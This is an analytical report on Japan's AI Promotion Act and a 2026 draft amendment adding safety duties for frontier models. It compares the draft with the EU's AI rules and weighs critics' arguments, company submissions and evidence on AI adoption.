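Under the AI Promotion Act, officials could ask the company about its safeguards and advise it to improve them, but the company could decline without a penalty. The basis for the request might also be open to dispute, since a working-group member noted that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed. If a criminal later used the assistant to attack a hospital, the police could pursue the criminal under existing law.

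Under the draft, the company would already have a duty to make the assistant refuse such requests. Officials could demand information because serious harm was likely. If they found the safeguards inadequate, they would recommend changes, then order them, and penalise the company if it disobeyed the order. A company that fixed the problem after the recommendation would face no penalty, even if it had neglected its safeguards for a year. This is lenient on honest mistakes, but gives careless companies little reason to act before officials notice.

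The test of use in Japan could also miss a model like Mythos, which might have too few users there to qualify because its developer withheld it from general release over its abilities. Models with downloadable weights pose a different problem, because an order to the developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have.

### How close is the draft to the EU's rules?

The draft has much in common with the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both single out the most capable models, require providers to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and apply to foreign companies. Japan's safety duty would also be the kind of ex-ante rule that the party's white papers had largely avoided.

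The Japanese draft and the EU's rules differ greatly in scope and enforcement. The draft has no counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit, or to its training-content and copyright duties, which also cover less powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties even if the provider has not disobeyed an order.

The draft is closer to the February 2024 concept paper, which also limited its duties to frontier models and penalised failures to report or obey orders. The earlier proposal was stricter in some ways, with regular reports, inspections and a duty to publish a model's limits. The change in 2026 was therefore partly a return to an option that the party had from the start but the government had not adopted.

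### Did Hirai change his mind?

Hirai's remarks at the October hearing were about the threat and public attitudes to it, so they don't show whether he had come to favour binding duties. The papers from his headquarters show a clearer change, from voluntary action with minimal hard law in 2024 to possible penalties in 2026. But colleagues wrote them, and the concept paper came from a working group within the same organisation while he led it. He may have changed his view along with his colleagues, or he may have accepted from the start that frontier AI could need binding rules. A statement from him on the safety duty or the penalties would help settle this.

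## What do critics on each side say, and does the evidence support them?

The critics of Japan's approach discussed here object to the AI Promotion Act or to Japanese policy in general, and none mentions Hirai by name. Their objections still matter for his headquarters' white papers because the Act put the papers' main idea into law.

### Can guidance move an unwilling company?

When the Diet debated the AI bill in 2025, some critics said that a best-efforts duty and a responsibility to cooperate were not enough. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University who sat on the government study group behind the law, recalls the criticism in Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026). He calls the law "semi-hard law", a statute without sanctions. The government told the Diet that the duty to cooperate, though firmly worded, only required companies to make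 their best efforts.

Lawmakers in both houses also attached supplementary resolutions to the bill, and the Cabinet Office lists these alongside the Act. Such resolutions set out how lawmakers want the government to carry out a law. They have no legal force, so they can't give officials any power over companies beyond what the Act provides.

The best reply is that Japanese companies usually follow guidance anyway. Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, gives several reasons. A company that ignores a guideline risks its reputation and government support, and may bring stricter regulation on itself. Leading companies often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes it awkward to ignore those guidelines later. Many technology companies already followed the earlier guidance that the ministries merged into the AI Guidelines for Business.

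Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reach a similar view in a review for the journal *Risk Sciences*. They think Japan's tradition of administrative guidance lets voluntary guidelines act as real constraints, according to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*.

This reply is more convincing for a company with a head office in Tokyo and a long relationship with a ministry than for a foreign developer that sells over the internet. Yoshinaga thinks foreign companies that ignore guidelines also risk restrictions on their operations, but officials would need some other law to impose those restrictions. Her argument also relies partly on the fear of stricter rules, and that threat is less believable when the government promises that Japan will remain the easiest country for AI.

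The limited evidence available supports the critics, at least on whether companies will share information voluntarily. Some companies refused to cooperate with the government's Article 16 investigations. At the 2026 working group's first meeting, on 28 October, members said voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and not in others, according to minutes cited by 日本時事新聞. One view was that some disclosure might now need binding law. None of this shows that companies ignore the guidelines on how to build and use AI. Yoshinaga herself says the model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

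### Must officials wait for harm?

A second objection is that the government can investigate only after AI has hurt someone. Members of the working group saw this limit in Article 16 and asked whether officials could demand reports when an infringement of rights was merely likely.

The objection is partly overstated. Under the bill's text, reproduced in Hirano's March 2025 slides, only the analysis of individual cases depends on a past infringement, so officials can look into a risk early. But they can't make a company answer their questions, either before or after the harm.

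Hirano defends waiting for evidence before adding penalties. He argues that many AI risks are still speculative and that it is hard to define an offence for a problem that has not yet arisen. The government, he says, should enforce existing law first and use any gaps it finds as the factual basis for new legislation. He cites the Equal Employment Opportunity Act as a precedent because it was not a regulatory law at first but became one as society changed.

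That is a reasonable way to deal with common harms, since lawmakers can learn from each case. It works less well for rare disasters. According to KeAi Publishing, Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare, high-impact events. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, even the first case could be a disaster that the law should have prevented.

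Waiting also fails when victims can't see the harm. For example, students from Hirano's seminar told him that companies had rejected them after AI interviews. They didn't know why and thought there was nothing they could do. Without complaints from applicants like these, the wait-and-see approach lacks the evidence it relies on.

A panel of the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission is examining how AI influences consumers' decisions. In its draft report outline of 26 November 2026, the panel stresses preventive measures that do not depend on anyone recognising harm, 日本時事新聞 reported. Such measures need not be hard law, but the panel's concern extends to everyday products, which the draft amendment to the AI Promotion Act would mostly not cover.

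### What can individuals and creators do?

People who think an automated decision has wronged them may lack a practical remedy. Hirano was concerned about this before the Act. His slides describe two American disputes that he thinks Japan should learn from.

In Houston, the school district used a private company's algorithm to score teachers, and dismissed some of the lowest-scoring teachers or declined to renew their contracts. The company treated its source code as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't reproduce their scores or check them for mistakes. A court held that this raised a problem under due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state.

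In Michigan, the unemployment insurance agency used an automated system to identify fraudulent claims. According to Hirano, 93% of its findings were wrong. Claimants sued the officials responsible, and an appeals court let their due process claim proceed.

Both cases partly support the defenders of existing law, because the courts used constitutional rights much older than AI. But the claimants could sue only after losing jobs or benefits. And the rights they used restrain public bodies, so they would do little for someone rejected by a private employer's software.

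Public pressure can help in the private sector. According to Science Portal, an American company stopped offering AI assessments of job interviews after a civil rights organisation complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. This didn't require a general AI law, but it did require an organisation with knowledge of the product and the resources to challenge it, which a single applicant usually lacks.

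Creators face a different difficulty because Japan has amended its Copyright Act to make it easier to train AI models, as Yoshinaga notes. Existing law may therefore favour the developer over an illustrator who objects to the training itself. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help, because the Diet intended the law to have this effect.

Creators would also gain little from the draft amendment, because its new powers cover only risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

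### Would new duties deter companies?

The working group also heard the opposite worry, according to minutes cited by 日本時事新聞 that do not identify the speakers. One member thought companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a law applied to them. Another view was that AI legislation should not take on every risk that privacy or industry law can handle. These are objections to a badly drawn law rather than to binding law as such.

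Officials largely accepted both points. In their outline of 18 November, they rejected a single law for all AI risks and said that any duties should come with clear criteria, 日本時事新聞 reported. But they have not yet set the performance threshold. This uncertainty matters most to developers whose next model might cross it, while a company selling a simple scheduling tool has little reason to worry wherever the threshold is set.

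Another concern was that duties the government can't enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, made the same argument to the group. The outline addresses this, at least formally, by including foreign services with a certain amount of use in Japan.

Enforcement is harder, but how hard depends on the developer. The government has some influence over Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which took part in the group's hearing and have Japanese customers to lose. It has much less influence over a model with downloadable weights whose developer nobody can identify, a problem that members raised at the first meeting.

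The argument about foreign rivals doesn't support soft law either. If Japanese companies follow guidelines because of their ties to ministries, as Yoshinaga argues, guidelines also burden them more than their foreign competitors. A law enforceable against both would be fairer to Japanese companies than guidance that only they take seriously.

### What the companies asked for

The group heard from six companies on 11 November. The submissions from OpenAI Japan and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI are not public. 日本時事新聞 summarised three others, and readers can compare those summaries with the outline officials produced a week later.

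| Company | Main requests | The outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Japan | Binding rules for frontier developers only; incident reports and half-yearly risk reports; one evaluation and one report that several countries accept | Binding duties for the most capable AI; serious-incident reports; consistency with foreign rules, with no promise to accept foreign reports |
| Google | No duties before release; incident reports mainly for serious harm that has occurred in Japan | A duty to take safety measures; officials can also seek information when serious harm is likely |
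| SB Intuitions | Reports limited to what is necessary; protection for trade secrets; equal treatment of foreign services | Protection for sensitive information; no duplicate paperwork; foreign services included |

The companies did not uniformly oppose regulation. Anthropic said that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, which is close to what critics of soft law argue. Google warned against a "rigid" approach but also wanted safety standards to apply to all providers, regardless of their size, their country or whether they release their models' weights.

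Each position also suits the company that holds it. A developer that already reports to regulators in California and the EU would save money if Japan accepted the same documents, and Anthropic proposed that Japan also accept reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process. A company with many products has more to lose from pre-release duties. SB Intuitions competes with larger foreign developers and would benefit from a law that covers them. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the duties would cost a smaller developer little.

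Google's proposal to focus incident reports on harm that has already occurred would bring back the weakness members saw in Article 16. On this point, the outline is closer to what critics of soft law want.

### Is the contrast with the EU overstated?

A third group of commentators thinks the usual picture of a permissive Japan and a strict EU is too simple. Japan combines general guidelines with binding laws for particular sectors, an approach that Yoshinaga says people sometimes mistake for "hands-off" regulation. For instance, companies that trade securities with high-speed algorithms must register and manage their risks, and large digital platforms have legal duties on transparency and fairness. Road traffic law allows highly automated cars only under certain conditions.

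Hiroki Habuka explains the reasoning behind this in the March 2025 CSIS discussion. He says AI often amplifies existing risks rather than creating new ones, so the ministry that knows an industry should adapt that industry's rules. Habuka helped design this policy at the economy ministry and now heads an association of nearly 100 companies concerned with AI governance, so he knows the subject well but has a professional stake in the approach.

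Habuka also pointed to growing worries within the EU that overregulation might hinder innovation. The EU's later decision to postpone its obligations for high-risk AI systems supports his point.

The two scholars are right that Japan does not leave AI unregulated, but this narrows the contrast with the EU less than it first appears to. Several of the reforms they cite removed obstacles to AI. Yoshinaga's list of changes to hard law includes amendments to copyright and personal data law that made training easier, and Habuka mentions reforms that let companies use AI to comply with rules that once required paper documents or visual inspections. The EU also has sectoral laws, on data protection, medical devices and vehicles, so a fair comparison includes sectoral laws on both sides. The main difference is still that the EU has added general AI duties and Japan has not.

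Later events give less support to Habuka's account of the 2024 proposals for binding law. He described them as something of an exception to Japan's usual policy, probably influenced by developments abroad. The government's return to similar proposals in 2026 suggests that the concern behind them was lasting. He also cited the October 2024 election as a reason for the lighter 2025 law, because it left no party in control of the Diet and made major legislation harder to pass. The Act's lack of penalties may therefore reflect what could pass as well as what the government thought best.

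Wang and Yokoyama feared that writing a preference for promoting AI into law might make it hard to regulate later, according to KeAi Publishing. The draft amendment, outlined about 18 months after the Diet passed the Act, suggests that the Act does not prevent later regulation. It may still make regulation harder, because officials continue to treat promotion as the starting point.

### Do lighter rules lead to more AI use?

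The central claim behind the slogan is that lighter rules will help Japan catch up. According to Wang and Yokoyama's review, personal use of generative AI in Japan has risen sharply since the Act passed, and the share of companies trying it has come close to international levels. At first sight, this supports the claim.

But it is hard to credit light regulation with the increase. The Act didn't relieve companies of any AI-specific burden, so their legal duties were almost the same before and after. It may have helped by signalling political support or coordinating ministries, but a stricter law could have done the same. AI products also improved greatly over the same period, which would have attracted new users under almost any law.

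The results also depend on what counts as using AI. Wang and Yokoyama distinguish trying AI from integrating it into an organisation's work, and the gap between large and small companies in integration has not narrowed. Wang explains that promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not give small companies the money, technical staff or managerial authority to replace old systems. An exemption from EU-style paperwork would not provide these either.

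Figures for individual industries support the same conclusion. Only 8.9% of organisations in health, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport had introduced or used generative AI, according to material for a government panel on 26 October 2026, reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). These industries have severe labour shortages, so the case for AI should be strongest there. They operate under the same AI Promotion Act as every other industry, so a light AI law is clearly not enough to produce high use. Strict medical rules might explain part of the low figure for health care, but not the one for logistics.

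Investment figures are also hard to interpret. The government's figures for Japan's gap with the United States date from 2023, before either Japan's Act or the EU's was in force. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 forecast that AI-related investment in Japan, such as spending on data centres, will triple from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029. The forecast covers a different kind of spending from the 2023 figures, so comparing them can't show whether Japan is catching up. Data centre investment also depends on electricity, land and demand for computing, regardless of how the law treats AI models.

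The evidence on trust supports the slogan less well, because low trust in current rules may be holding back AI use in Japan. Wang and Yokoyama's surveys fit this explanation. Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that reluctance to use AI comes mainly from a lack of trust.

The link between trust and use remains a hypothesis. Among the four countries in the government's comparison, China had the most trust in current rules and the most individual users, and Japan ranked last on both. But Americans used AI more than Germans did, though they trusted the rules less. People may also come to trust AI because they use it. The four countries differ in language, age, income and working habits, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one law.

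Timing also limits comparisons between Japan and the EU. The EU's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so current adoption figures can show at most how companies are preparing for them. A better test would compare similar software companies in the EU, with and without products on the high-risk list, before and after that date. If sales and investment fell only among companies with listed products, this would be much stronger evidence for the Japanese argument than any national ranking. Researchers would also need to measure wrongful rejections and other harms, since a rule can be worth having even if it slows sales.
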